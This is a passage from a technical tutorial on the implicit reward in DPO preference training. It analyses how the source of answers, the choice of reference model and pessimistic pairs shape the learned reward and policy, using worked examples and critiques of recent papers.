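The exact fit depends on the chosen and rejected answers being independent, and it can fail if someone makes the rejected answer by damaging the chosen one. Pukdee and colleagues show that minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss then gives the reward whose predicted choices are closest to the real ones in KL divergence. Each pair of answers is weighted by how often it occurs, so fitting common pairs well takes priority over fitting rare ones.

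Pairing answers from two sources causes a problem when the source determines the label. If a person instead reads both answers and picks the better one regardless of source, the reward reflects that person's preference.

With a perfect fit, DPO sets β times the log-ratio equal to log(P/Q) plus a constant, so the policy is

π(y) ∝ ref(y) · ( P(y)/Q(y) )^(1/β)

where ∝ means equal up to a factor that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose β = 1. If the reference model is Q, the policy is P, and DPO has merely copied the stronger source. If the reference model is P, the policy is proportional to P²/Q, which lies beyond P: each log-probability moves as far from P as P was from Q, apart from the constant. The second case is close to common practice, because developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers first. At β = 0.1 the policy would be proportional to P¹¹/Q¹⁰.

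### A wrong list beats a correct paragraph

Suppose that P answers correctly 80% of the time and uses a bulleted list 90% of the time. Q answers correctly 60% of the time and uses a bulleted list 30% of the time. Within each source, correctness and list use are independent.

| Answer | P | Q | P/Q | log(P/Q) | Policy ∝ P²/Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, list | 0.72 | 0.18 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.909 |
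| Wrong, list | 0.18 | 0.12 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.085 |
| Correct, plain | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.19 | −1.66 | 0.005 |
| Wrong, plain | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.07 | −2.64 | 0.0005 |

The reward predicts that a wrong list beats a correct plain answer 1.5/(1.5 + 0.19), or about 89%, of the time. This matches the data. Out of 10,000 pairs, 756 have a wrong list from P and a correct plain answer from Q, while 96 have a correct plain answer from P and a wrong list from Q. Being a list multiplies the ratio by 21, compared with 2.7 for being correct.

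The usual test of a reward wouldn't detect this. On new pairs from the same two sources, the reward agrees with 83% of the labels, counting ties as half. A rule based only on lists would agree with 80%, and one based only on correctness would agree with 60%.

The policy still improves. With P as the reference model and β = 1, it is correct 91% of the time, up from 80%, and uses lists 99.5% of the time. But the same training produced a score that ranks wrong lists above correct paragraphs, which measuring only the policy's correctness would not reveal.

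### Differential information

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, develop the Bayesian reading of the ratio. Let X be a property that an answer may have, such as being safe or mathematically correct. Its probability depends on the answer alone, whichever model wrote it. Now condition the reference model on X, which makes answers more likely if they tend to have X. By Bayes' rule the result is

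π(y) = ref(y) · Pr(X | y) / Pr(X | ref)

so the ratio π/ref is proportional to the probability that answer y has the property. Rescaled to sum to one, the ratio is the distribution over answers that have X, if all answers were equally likely at the start. Won and colleagues call it the Differential Information Distribution, and describe it as the information that turns the reference model into the target policy.

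They also prove that a suitable X exists for any two policies that give every answer a positive probability. This limits what we can learn from the reading, since X may be safety or only "sounds like P". In the list example, the normalised ratio that turns Q into P is (0.69, 0.26, 0.03, 0.01) over the four kinds of answer. Lists make up 95% of this distribution, and correct answers 73%.

The main theorems concern chosen answers that come from the reference model and rejected ones that come from a source Q. They require a power law:

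ref(y)/Q(y) ∝ ( target(y)/ref(y) )^β

The step in log-probability from Q to the reference model has to be in the same direction as the step from the reference model to the target, and β times as long. The two-source reward, log(ref/Q), then equals β · log(target/ref) up to a constant, and DPO has its minimum at the target. Won and colleagues add that β times the log-ratio, plus any constant, is the only form of reward for which this works. With β · log π as the reward, no reference model, and β = 1, training on the list example with P as the chosen source would stop at (0.69, 0.26, 0.03, 0.01) instead of reaching P²/Q.

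The uniqueness result is correct but narrower than it sounds. For any reference model and any Q, some target satisfies the power law, namely ref · (ref/Q)^(1/β) after rescaling. The theorem identifies the policy DPO trains toward, and the log-ratio is the right reward for reaching it. Whether that policy is desirable depends on how Q differs from the reference model. Won and colleagues try to justify the power law by linking it to an ordering of the three policies by their margins, but their proof assumes margins so large that every predicted preference is close to 1. Gaps of 10 and 20 both predict more than 99.99%, so nearly equal predictions don't show that the ratios follow a power law.

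The more useful result comes from solving the condition for Q, which gives the ideal source of rejected answers:

Q(y) ∝ ref(y) · ( ref(y)/target(y) )^β

Suppose the reference model is correct 80% of the time and uses lists 90% of the time, and we want a policy that is correct 95% of the time with no change in lists. At β = 1, the ideal source of rejected answers is correct 46% of the time. At β = 0.1, it is correct 77% of the time, only slightly worse than the reference model, because a small β amplifies small differences. In both cases it uses lists exactly 90% of the time. A rejected source has to match the reference model in every trait that training should not change. As Won and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can sample from this ideal source without already knowing the target, but we can check a candidate source against it one trait at a time.

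Their synthetic test used 32 possible answers instead of text. They drew the reference model's log-probabilities at random, used a sharper or flatter version of that model as the target, and built the rejected source to satisfy the power law with β = 1. A policy trained with log π as its reward converged to the normalised ratio, and DPO converged to the target. Four other losses, SLiC, ORPO, SimPO and Cal-DPO, ended further from the target even after a search over their settings. These results confirm the algebra, but on data built to satisfy its assumptions.

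For a test on real data, they trained Mistral 7B on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro, with β at 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02. One version used β times the log-ratio as its reward and the other used β · log π. A separate 27-billion-parameter reward model then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 test prompts, and the log-ratio version scored higher on both datasets. Won and colleagues conclude that the labels in such datasets describe the change from the reference model to the target better than they describe the target itself. A simpler explanation fits equally well: the second version has nothing holding it to a competent starting model, so its answers may deteriorate whatever the labels contain. The test supports keeping the reference model in the loss. It doesn't separate preference from source, because a policy that learned to sound like P might also earn a higher score.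 (The same work uses the entropy of the normalised ratio to explain why chosen answers often become less likely during DPO.)

### A stronger model's answers over a weaker one's

Labels that record only which model wrote each answer can train good policies. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started from the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model behind Tülu 3 and replaced Tülu 3's preference data. The original recipe collects answers from strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and has GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. The new recipe takes every chosen answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without a judge. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, the new policy matched Tülu 3, even though the chosen answers came from a model no stronger than the one being trained.

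In a smaller experiment in the same work, Geng and colleagues came close to the case where P is the reference model. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer 50,000 prompts and trained it to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B Llama model. They also tried reversing the pairs, and fine-tuning the model on its own answers alone.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
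| DPO, own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers over its own | 63.2 |
| Fine-tuning on own answers | 62.7 |

No chosen answer was better than what the model could already write, so the gain of 0.4 points must come from the contrast between the chosen answers and those from the weaker source. The gain is small, but the reversed pairs lowered the score, as the formula predicts.

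Their toy experiment on formatting shows most clearly what "going past P" means. Llama 3.2 3B normally averages 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO with three-heading answers chosen over two-heading answers raised it to 81.1, with almost every word becoming a heading. Reversing the pairs gave 1.1, and using pairs with three headings on both sides gave 6.1. No answer in the data had more than three headings, so the labels don't determine how an answer with 80 should be ranked. The model extrapolated the trend from two headings to three far beyond the data. An implicit reward computed from that policy would presumably rate an answer with 80 headings very highly, even though nobody expressed that preference.

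With the Qwen pairs, the trend includes enough real quality to maintain benchmark scores. It also includes every other habit that differs between the 3B and 1.5B models, and benchmark scores don't measure how much each habit contributes to the reward. Geng and colleagues accept that the 1.5B model sometimes writes the better answer. In those pairs, the label correctly identifies the source but marks the worse answer as preferred.

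Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, studied what a reasoning model learns from such pairs. They trained Nemotron-8B with DPO, took every rejected solution from the model s1-3B, and varied the model that wrote the chosen ones. A judge model rated each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as whether each step follows from the last. On that quality, the average gap between chosen and rejected solutions was 0.96 points when s1-7B wrote the chosen ones and 2.08 when Nemotron-49B did. As the gap grew, mathematics scores hardly changed, but science and code scores rose steadily. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the wider quality gap. However, all five ratings rose together as the chosen source changed, and the source's family and writing habits changed too, so the experiment doesn't show which difference the model learned from.

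In another experiment, Lee and colleagues removed differences in source by having one model, Nemotron-4B, write both answers in every pair, so that only correctness varied. The base model scored about 71.1% on mathematics. Training on correct-over-incorrect pairs raised this to 73.0%, but every other combination, including incorrect over correct, also raised it, to at least 71.9%. Lee and colleagues infer that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. That doesn't explain why the reversed pairs helped. If correct solutions also tend to be better reasoned, the reversed pairs tend to favor worse reasoning, and the score should have fallen below 71.1%. It is safer to conclude that a gain of a point or two on a benchmark is poor evidence about what the labels contained.

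### Which difference training picks up first

The discussion so far has assumed a perfect fit, but real training stops before that, so it also matters which differences a model learns fastest. Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, studied this with sets of statements that do or don't match a persona, such as agreeableness. They trained the last layer of Llama 2 7B with DPO to answer "Yes" to the 500 statements that match and "No" to the 500 that don't. They measured how distinguishable the two groups are by the distance between their average internal representations. The loss fell fastest for the most distinguishable personas. When they trained two personas together, the more distinguishable one usually improved first.

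The theorem behind this gives an upper bound on how far the weights can move in a given number of steps, and the bound is larger for more distinguishable behaviours. A larger bound doesn't prove that the weights move further, so the main evidence is the measurements. More directly, Im and Li show that the first training step follows the average of the behaviours' difference vectors. If two behaviours are unrelated and one is three times as distinguishable as the other, the first step therefore improves the more distinguishable one nine times as much.

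Their behaviours belong to separate prompts, but the same arithmetic applies to traits that compete within an answer. Suppose a simple reward has one weight for correctness and one for lists, both starting at zero. P and Q differ by 0.2 in how often they are correct and by 0.6 in how often they use lists. The first step changes the weights in proportion to those differences, so lists contribute nine times as much as correctness to the growth of the average margin (0.36 against 0.04). Stopping early wouldn't prevent this, because lists outweigh correctness from the first step. In real data the most visible difference may be length, tone or layout.

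### Answers from a single pool

We can avoid the problem by taking both answers from the same model and letting a judge choose. In best-of-N sampling, a common version of this, a model writes N answers, the judge's favourite becomes the chosen answer, and a different one becomes the rejected answer. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out which reward this produces when the judge makes no mistakes.

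Start with the easiest case, where the rejected answer is a fresh draw from the same model. Let F(y) be the share of the model's answers that are no better than y, and F⁻(y) the share that are strictly worse. With no ties in quality, y is the best of N with probability F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N: the chance that all N answers are no better than y, minus the chance that all are worse. This is the two-source case again, with the best-of-N distribution as P and the model itself as Q, so the reward is

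log( ( F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N ) / base(y) )

plus a constant for the prompt, where base(y) is the model's own probability of y. The two "sources" now differ only through the judge's choices, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that the reward ranks answers exactly as the judge does.

The size of a reward gap reflects the two answers' positions in the pool and the developer's choice of N. When each single answer is rare, as long answers are, the formula reduces to roughly (N − 1) · log F(y) plus a constant. If one answer is better than 90% of the pool and another is better than 45%, their reward gap is (N − 1) · log 2. The predicted odds are then 2 to 1 for N = 2, 8 to 1 for N = 4, and 32,768 to 1 for N = 16, even though the judge's opinion of the two answers hasn't changed.

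In practice, the rejected answer usually comes from the same N candidates, and is either picked at random or the worst of them. The chosen answer is then always the better one, so no pair of answers appears with conflicting labels, and a larger reward gap always lowers the loss. An unrestricted reward therefore has no finite optimum, and the gaps depend on whatever stops them from growing. For rewards restricted to a bounded range, Pukdee and colleagues show that the gaps approach those of the independent case as N increases. The average squared difference between the two sets of gaps is at most a constant divided by N − 1 when the rejected answer is random, and shrinks exponentially when it is the worst.

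When N is large, the chosen answers cluster at the top and middling answers are rarely compared with each other, so the data are less useful for ranking them. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating answers is the bottleneck.

For full rankings of several answers, Haldar and colleagues prove that the optimal implicit reward never reverses the true order, under the conditions described earlier for p⁺/p⁻. The policy's probabilities follow that order only if β is small enough. For the Bradley–Terry rewards of A, B and C, their inequality implies that the policy ranks C above B only when β is below log 2/log 3, or about 0.63.

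The proof assumes that all the candidates come from one pool. Suppose instead that each pair contains one answer from a weak model and one from a strong model, and that the judge is always right. A weak-model answer that beats 40% of the strong model's answers gets a p⁺/p⁻ of 0.67. A slightly worse answer from the strong model is compared with the weak model's answers, beats 70% of them, and gets 2.33. The ratio then ranks the worse answer higher, although every label is correct. In their experiments, Haldar and colleagues rank one answer from each of five models of varying ability, so their candidates don't come from a single pool. DPO avoids this error because its loss compares the two answers in each actual pair.

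### Three checks on a dataset

This check requires a record, for every answer, of the name and version of the model that wrote it, the instructions the model received, and the rule that set the label. By the converse theorem, the preference odds can't replace this information. The next step is to count how often each source wins against every other source it is compared with. If one source in a pair always wins, the label may only identify which model wrote the answer, and the implicit reward should be read as log(P/Q) until other evidence shows that it measures more than that.

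The next step is to test the reward on pairs from a single source, with new labels from people or from a judge who can't see where the answers came from. Average accuracy on such pairs can still mislead. In the list example, when one answer from Q is correct and another is wrong, the reward prefers the correct one 79% of the time. But it fails on every pair in which only the wrong answer is a list, and on no others. The test set therefore needs enough pairs in which the worse answer has more of the suspected trait.

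A final check is to train a classifier to tell from the text alone which source wrote an answer, without using preference labels. On held-out pairs, the classifier predicts that the answer more typical of P will win. With pure two-source data, a perfect classifier and a perfectly fitted reward make identical predictions, since the classifier's log-odds are also log(P/Q) up to a constant. With judged data, better models write better answers, so a high classifier score doesn't show whether the labels reflect preference or only the source. Pairs where the new labels contradict the classifier are more informative. If the implicit reward agrees with the classifier on most of those pairs, it is mainly detecting the source.

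## Choose the reference model

Even with good labels, the developer still has to choose the reference model, which supplies the denominator of the log-ratio. The reference model sets the zero point of the implicit reward, acts as a prior that carries its tendencies into the policy, and determines how strongly each training pair influences the policy.

### Same preferences, different policy

In the three-answer example, with preference odds of 1 : 2 : 4 and β = 1, the reference model (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) leads to the policy (0.375, 0.375, 0.25). With a uniform reference model, which gives each answer one third, the policy becomes (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), the preference odds scaled to sum to one. C goes from least likely to most likely, although the preferences are the same.

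With real text the prior is much stronger. Suppose the reference model's log-probability is 20 lower for an excellent answer than for a mediocre one, as can happen with long answers. With β = 1, the two become equally likely only if the reward gap is also 20, meaning people prefer the excellent answer about 485 million times for each time they prefer the mediocre one. With β = 0.1, a gap of 2 is enough, which corresponds to preference odds of about 7 to 1. Answers that the reference model almost never gives therefore stay rare unless their reward is large compared with β.

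### Same policy, different score

Now keep the original policy, (0.375, 0.375, 0.25), but score it against the uniform reference. The ratios are 1.125, 1.125 and 0.75, so the implicit rewards are 0.12, 0.12 and −0.29. C has fallen from first to last. With a perfect fit, the error in a reward gap is easy to calculate:

measured gap = reward gap + β × ( margin under the training reference − margin under the scoring reference )

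For C against A, this is 1.39 + (−1.79 − 0), or −0.41 after rounding. The added term has nothing to do with preferences. Scoring should use the same reference model and β as training, so a DPO model published without its reference is incomplete as a scorer.

### How the reference weights the pairs

Each training step tries to raise the policy margin of the pairs in it. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, call the reference model a "data weight adjuster", because the pull of each pair is proportional to

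weight = σ( β × reference margin − β × policy margin )

Each pair's weight is the probability, according to the current implicit reward, that the rejected answer would win. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, which falls as training fits the pair. At the optimum in the example, pairs with C chosen over A have a weight of 0.2, and pairs with A chosen over C have a weight of 0.8. Since C wins 80% of these comparisons, the gradients from the two kinds of pairs cancel and the policy stops changing.

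If we start from the same policy but use the uniform reference, the weights already differ at the first step, with 0.86 for C over A and 0.14 for A over C. A pair gets more weight when the reference favours the chosen answer more strongly than the policy does.

### What each choice aims at

The table shows the policy that results from a perfect fit under different reference models, with the same preferences and β = 1. The "stronger model" is one whose response probabilities are already proportional to the preference odds.

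| Reference | Policy for A, B, C | What counts as aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.375, 0.375, 0.25 | The starting model's habits, shifted towards what people prefer |
| Stronger model | 0.048, 0.190, 0.762 | The stronger model's habits, shifted the same way |
| Policy already trained on these labels | 0.176, 0.353, 0.471 | The starting model's habits, with the labels counted twice |
| Policy, copied into the reference twice during training | 0.064, 0.255, 0.681 | Increasingly, only the best-liked answer |
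| Even mixture of starting and stronger model | 0.160, 0.319, 0.521 | Answers plausible under both models, shifted towards what people prefer |
| None (uniform) | 0.143, 0.286, 0.571 | What people prefer, however unusual the answer |

### The fine-tuned starting model

The usual reference is the fine-tuned model that training starts from. Every answer then begins with an implicit reward of zero, so any later change in the ratio comes from training. The policy also stays close to a model that already writes well, but this keeps it close to that model's faults too. β controls how close the policy stays.

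*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) tested DPO at several values of β on two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Tulu 2, using UltraFeedback response pairs scored by GPT-4. The main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compares another model's answers with its own, and the score is corrected for the judge's bias toward longer answers. Mistral scored 7.6 before DPO, 14.0 after DPO with β = 0.1, 16.3 with β = 0.01, and 12.4 with β = 0.005. Tulu 2 did best with β = 0.02 and produced degenerate text with β = 0.005.

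The same runs show that the prior weakens as β falls. On held-out pairs at β = 0.1, Mistral's implicit reward matched 72% of the labels, while the policy's own probabilities matched only 50%. At β = 0.005, the figures were 77% and 70%. But a small β also allowed extreme changes to a few tokens. Among the common tokens that changed most, the end-of-answer token lost the most probability, and answers grew longer. Part of the log-ratio in such a policy therefore reflects a change in when it stops writing.

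Another drawback appears when the reference is already optimal on some prompts and poor on others. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves that if minimising the DPO loss brings the policy closer to the optimum on the poor prompts, it must also move the policy away from the optimum on the good ones. The log-ratio gap is zero wherever policy and reference agree, and a nonzero gap fits almost any set of labels better. In the table's second row, for example, the reference is already at (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), but the resulting policy answers C 76% of the time. This is damage if the ideal policy answers in proportion to people's preferences, but not if the ideal is the highest average reward. RLHF with the same reference has the same optimum, so the problem isn't specific to DPO.

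### A stronger model

If the starting model limits the policy, a better reference model might help. Liu and colleagues tested this with Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which scored 20.6 on the same benchmark, and Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scored 34.4. The table gives the best score over several values of β.

| Policy being trained | Before DPO | Own starting model as reference | Mistral v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
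|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.6 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

They conclude that a stronger reference helps if it is compatible with the policy. Mistral v0.2 shares a base model with the first policy, and Tulu 2 comes from Llama 2. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results for four combinations. Tulu 2 and Llama 3 even split text into different tokens, which DPO allows because its loss uses only the log-probability of each whole answer.

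The one large gain seems to come more from imitating the reference than from using preferences better. The policy trained against Mistral v0.2 scored 20.3, just under the reference's own 20.6. With β = 10 it still scored 18.7, well above the best result with the starting model as the reference. At that β, a perfect fit to a 4-to-1 preference moves the margin only 0.14 beyond the reference's. When each pair has only one label, the label still determines which answer the loss favors, but the reference mostly determines how far the margin moves, because the loss raises the chosen answer's margin to about the reference's level and then almost stops.

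The implicit reward is harder to interpret when the reference is not the model that training starts from. Even before the first training step, the log-ratio reflects every difference between the two models, including size, training data and style, and none of these differences came from preference labels.

### A model already trained on the same preferences

Pan and colleagues get a different reference without an outside model. They first train the starting model with DPO, or with the reference-free method SimPO. They then return to the starting model and train it on the same pairs with DPO, using the first-round policy as the reference, which they call a guide. Liu and colleagues had tried the same thing with Mistral and gained half a point.

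The guide changes how much weight each pair has at the start of the second round. If the first round ended with an implicit reward gap of 2 on a pair, and β stays the same, the pair starts the second round with a weight of 0.88. A pair with a gap of −2 starts with 0.12. The second round therefore starts with more weight on the labels that the first round fit, and less on those that were hard to fit or conflicted with the rest. This helps if the hard labels are mistakes. But the labels that are easiest to fit may also be those that can be predicted from a shortcut, such as length or source, and the guide then gives those pairs extra weight.

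These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Starting model | DPO | Second round, DPO guide | SimPO | Second round, SimPO guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Base, fine-tuned | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Base, fine-tuned | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

The two Llama models scored 12.5 and 39.3 when trained with a guide, and 11.0 and 35.2 after two ordinary passes of DPO over the data, so extra training doesn't explain the gains.

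A target further from the original model might explain the gains, since the reference model already reflects the labels. If both rounds fit perfectly, the result is the same as one DPO run with the smaller constant β₁β₂/(β₁ + β₂). For the Llama Instruct model, two rounds at 0.05 are equivalent to one at 0.025, which was not in the search for the best single run. But for the Qwen base model, the constants were 0.005 and 0.2, which combine to 0.0049, so the target barely changed. The gain there probably came from the path training took, including the weights.

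To test which data a guiding reference model should be trained on, Pan and colleagues split UltraFeedback into two halves and trained one guiding model on each, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training half | DPO | Guide from the same half | Guide from the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11.6 | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Second | 13.9 | 14.1 | 13.8 |

They infer that a guide works better on pairs it has already seen. But the differences between guides are only 1.0 and 0.3 points, and a win rate of 13% on the benchmark's 805 prompts has a standard error of about one point, so they could be noise. The direction is still interesting because a guide trained on the other half adds information from tens of thousands of new labels, which should help if guides pass on general knowledge of what people prefer. If a guide trained on the same half does better, that would instead suggest that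 its value depends on how well it has fitted these particular labels.

Scoring also needs care, because the policy starts out less optimized than its reference. Suppose the guide is the example's optimal policy and the second round has moved the policy only halfway there, to (0.4875, 0.3375, 0.175). The ratios to the guide are 1.3, 0.9 and 0.7, so the implicit reward ranks the answers backwards, even though the policy has moved towards C. The rule of scoring with the training reference assumes that the policy has reached its target. If the fit is perfect, scoring with the starting model instead keeps the order right but inflates the reward gaps, by a factor of 41 with the Qwen base settings.

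### A reference that follows the policy

Another approach is to update the reference during training. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) calls this TR-DPO, for "trust region". A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. A soft update, made at every step, sets the reference's parameters to α times the policy's plus 1 − α times their old values. As DPO fits a pair, that pair's weight in the gradient shrinks, and each hard update returns all the pairs' weights to 0.5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead presents the method as a cure for a "stale reference", whose KL penalty grows until it dominates the loss, but DPO has no separate penalty term.

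Repeatedly copying the policy into the reference model removes the fixed target. If training fits perfectly between updates, each copy multiplies the policy by the exponential of reward/β once more, and the policy in the example moves towards always answering C. The original prior has less and less influence, and only the end of training limits the drift.

With Llama 3 8B Base, TR-DPO scored 27.3 (soft) and 27.7 (hard) on AlpacaEval 2, against 18.2 for DPO. But Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO score from *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), where the fine-tuned starting model scored 6.2, compared with 8.5 for theirs. For the Instruct model, where the gain was about 3 points, they also built pairs from eight answers per prompt instead of five. Their own head-to-head tests with Pythia models gave less consistent results. In dialogue, the soft version beat DPO with the 2.8B model (42%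 wins, 32% losses) but lost to it with the 6.9B model (35% wins, 41% losses).

Comparing the quality of policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model gives better evidence. For the 2.8B model, GPT-4 rated TR-DPO's answers higher in this comparison once the divergence was large. So a policy can move far from the starting model without being ruined, and a large log-ratio is not by itself a sign of damage.

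The ratio to the final reference is nearly useless as a score here. The Llama runs used τ = 32 for hard updates, so the reference was never more than 32 steps behind the model, and α = 0.8 for soft updates, which kept it only about one step behind. Immediately after a hard update, every answer has a reward of zero. The ratio to the starting model covers all of training, but no single β converts it into preference odds.

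### Several references

A developer can also combine several reference models. If the objective penalises a weighted average of the KL divergences from these models, the optimal policy is the same as with a single reference, their geometric mixture. This mixture is the product of the models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, rescaled to sum to one. The log-ratio to the mixture is the weighted average of the log-ratios to the separate models, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. If any one model gives an answer a probability near zero, the mixture gives it a low probability too.

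Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model against seven references of up to 14 billion parameters. The existing method weighted each reference by how far apart it placed the two answers in the training pair, whether or not it favoured the right one. They instead based the weights on validation pairs, the previous batch, or a procedure that tries references and favours those that seem to help. On pairs from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, all the new schemes beat the old ones. But ordinary DPO with a single reference beat every combination for six of the seven references, including the starting model itself. On UltraFeedback, only the combination weighted by validation accuracy beat the single references.

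From this they conclude that the reference is mainly a "check on grammatical coherence" and that one reference is enough. The evidence supports the second conclusion better than the first. They used 5,000 training pairs and one small policy, didn't fully tune β, and measured how often the policy gave the chosen answer a higher average log-probability per token, not how well it wrote. Liu and colleagues did judge the writing, and the choice of reference changed Mistral's score by 5 points. Even if several references lead to equally good policies, the implicit rewards aren't interchangeable, because each policy's reward has to be computed with the reference it was trained with as the denominator.

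### No reference

SimPO drops the reference and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward. With |y| as the number of tokens in an answer, the loss is

loss = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) · log π(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) · log π(y⁻ | x) − γ )

SimPO's constant γ sets a minimum lead for the chosen answer. In DPO, β times the reference margin takes its place and varies from pair to pair. Meng and colleagues want the reward to match the average log-probability, which guides generation. After DPO, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of their training pairs. With a fine-tuned Mistral base model, SimPO scored 21.5 on AlpacaEval 2, against 15.1 for DPO. In the later comparison by Pan and colleagues, SimPO kept a clear lead on base models but fell slightly behind DPO on the Instruct models, which were trained on pairs of their own answers.

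Without a reference model, something else has to keep the policy's text sensible. Liu and colleagues prove that using β · log π as the reward, with no other changes, corresponds to rewarding entropy, with an optimal policy proportional to exp(reward/β). This is equivalent to the uniform reference in the example, which had only three answers, all decent. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. For one good answer to match their combined probability at β = 0.1, its reward would have to be 108 higher than theirs. Preference pairs contain no gibberish, so their labels don't establish that gap.

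In practice the starting model still acts as a prior, because training begins from its parameters and stays close to them. Meng and colleagues attribute this to a small learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of language models. They also found that SimPO drifted towards long, poor answers without the division by length. When Liu and colleagues trained Mistral with plain β · log π, it scored 12.8, against 16.3 for DPO, and its answers were 3.6 times as long as the starting model's.

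*ORPO* (2024) instead restrains the policy with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, which keeps them likely, and adds a preference term. This term compares odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. *ORPO* argues that odds suppress rejected answers less harshly than a ratio of probabilities would. If p is 0.6 for the chosen answer, a gap of 1 in log-odds requires a p of 0.36 for the rejected one, while a gap of 1 in log p requires 0.22. *RainbowPO* (2024) shows that whenever the chosen answer has the higher p, the log-odds gap is larger than the gap in log p, which is SimPO's measure before scaling. In a setting comparable to Liu and colleagues' Mistral runs, ORPO scored 14.7. It beat an earlier DPO model with β = 0.1, which scored 13.4, but did not beat Liu and colleagues' DPO model with β = 0.01.

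These substitutes work less well when the policy learns from its own fresh answers. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and with an entropy bonus. The KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the reference model because it grows with the drift. The entropy bonus for an answer instead grows as the answer becomes less likely. With Pythia 2.8B, training with the entropy bonus did not improve on the starting model at any of six bonus strengths, although the KL version trained stably at a learning rate at least ten times higher. Each setting had only one run, but the failure was consistent across the six strengths.

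A policy trained without a reference model has no natural denominator for a log-ratio. Its own reward, the average log-probability, ranks answers even before training, so a high score may only mean that an answer is fluent and ordinary. The size of a SimPO reward gap is also hard to interpret. For C against A alone, setting γ to 1 raises the best-fitting odds from 4:1 to 8.6:1. Dividing by the starting model's probabilities doesn't recover the preferences either. For the reference-free policy (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), the resulting ratios imply that people prefer C to A by 24:1. The true odds are 4:1, and the estimate is six times too high because the starting model gives A six times as often as C.

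## Find the pairs on which the reference disagrees with the labels

DPO can learn the right reward for two answers and still produce a policy that is more likely to generate the worse one. This happens on pessimistic pairs, where the reference model gives the rejected answer the higher probability. Close to half the pairs in two versions of UltraFeedback are pessimistic. A developer can find these pairs before training.

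### The reward's order and the policy's order

With a perfect fit, the policy margin (the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected one's) equals the reference margin plus the reward gap divided by β. A negative reference margin therefore pulls the policy margin down, and may pull it below zero. In the three-answer example, every pair is pessimistic. With β = 1:

| Pair, better answer first | People who agree | Reference margin | Reward gap | Policy margin |
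|---|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | 80% | −1.79 | 1.39 | −0.41 |
| C over B | 67% | −1.10 | 0.69 | −0.41 |
| B over A | 67% | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The implicit reward ranks the answer people chose above the other one in all three rows, but the policy doesn't in any of them.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measure both reward accuracy, the share of pairs on which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward, and ranking accuracy, the share on which the policy gives the chosen answer the higher probability. They consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because a deployed model samples answers according to the policy's probabilities, not their ratio to the reference's.

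Setting the policy margin to zero shows how strong a preference must be to overcome the reference. A perfectly fitted policy gives the chosen answer of a pessimistic pair the higher probability only if the share of people who prefer it exceeds

σ( −β × reference margin )

For C against A this is 6/7, or about 86%, and only 80% of people prefer C. Any β below 0.77 would reverse the order. Real answers have much larger margins, so β matters more:

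| Reference margin | Share needed at β = 0.1 | Share needed at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 62% | 51% |
| −20 | 88% | 55% |
| −47 | 99.1% | 62% |
| −100 | 99.995% | 73% |

The Mistral runs by Liu and colleagues fit this pattern, since the policy's own ranking of the responses matched far more of the labels when β was small.

### How often the two orders agree

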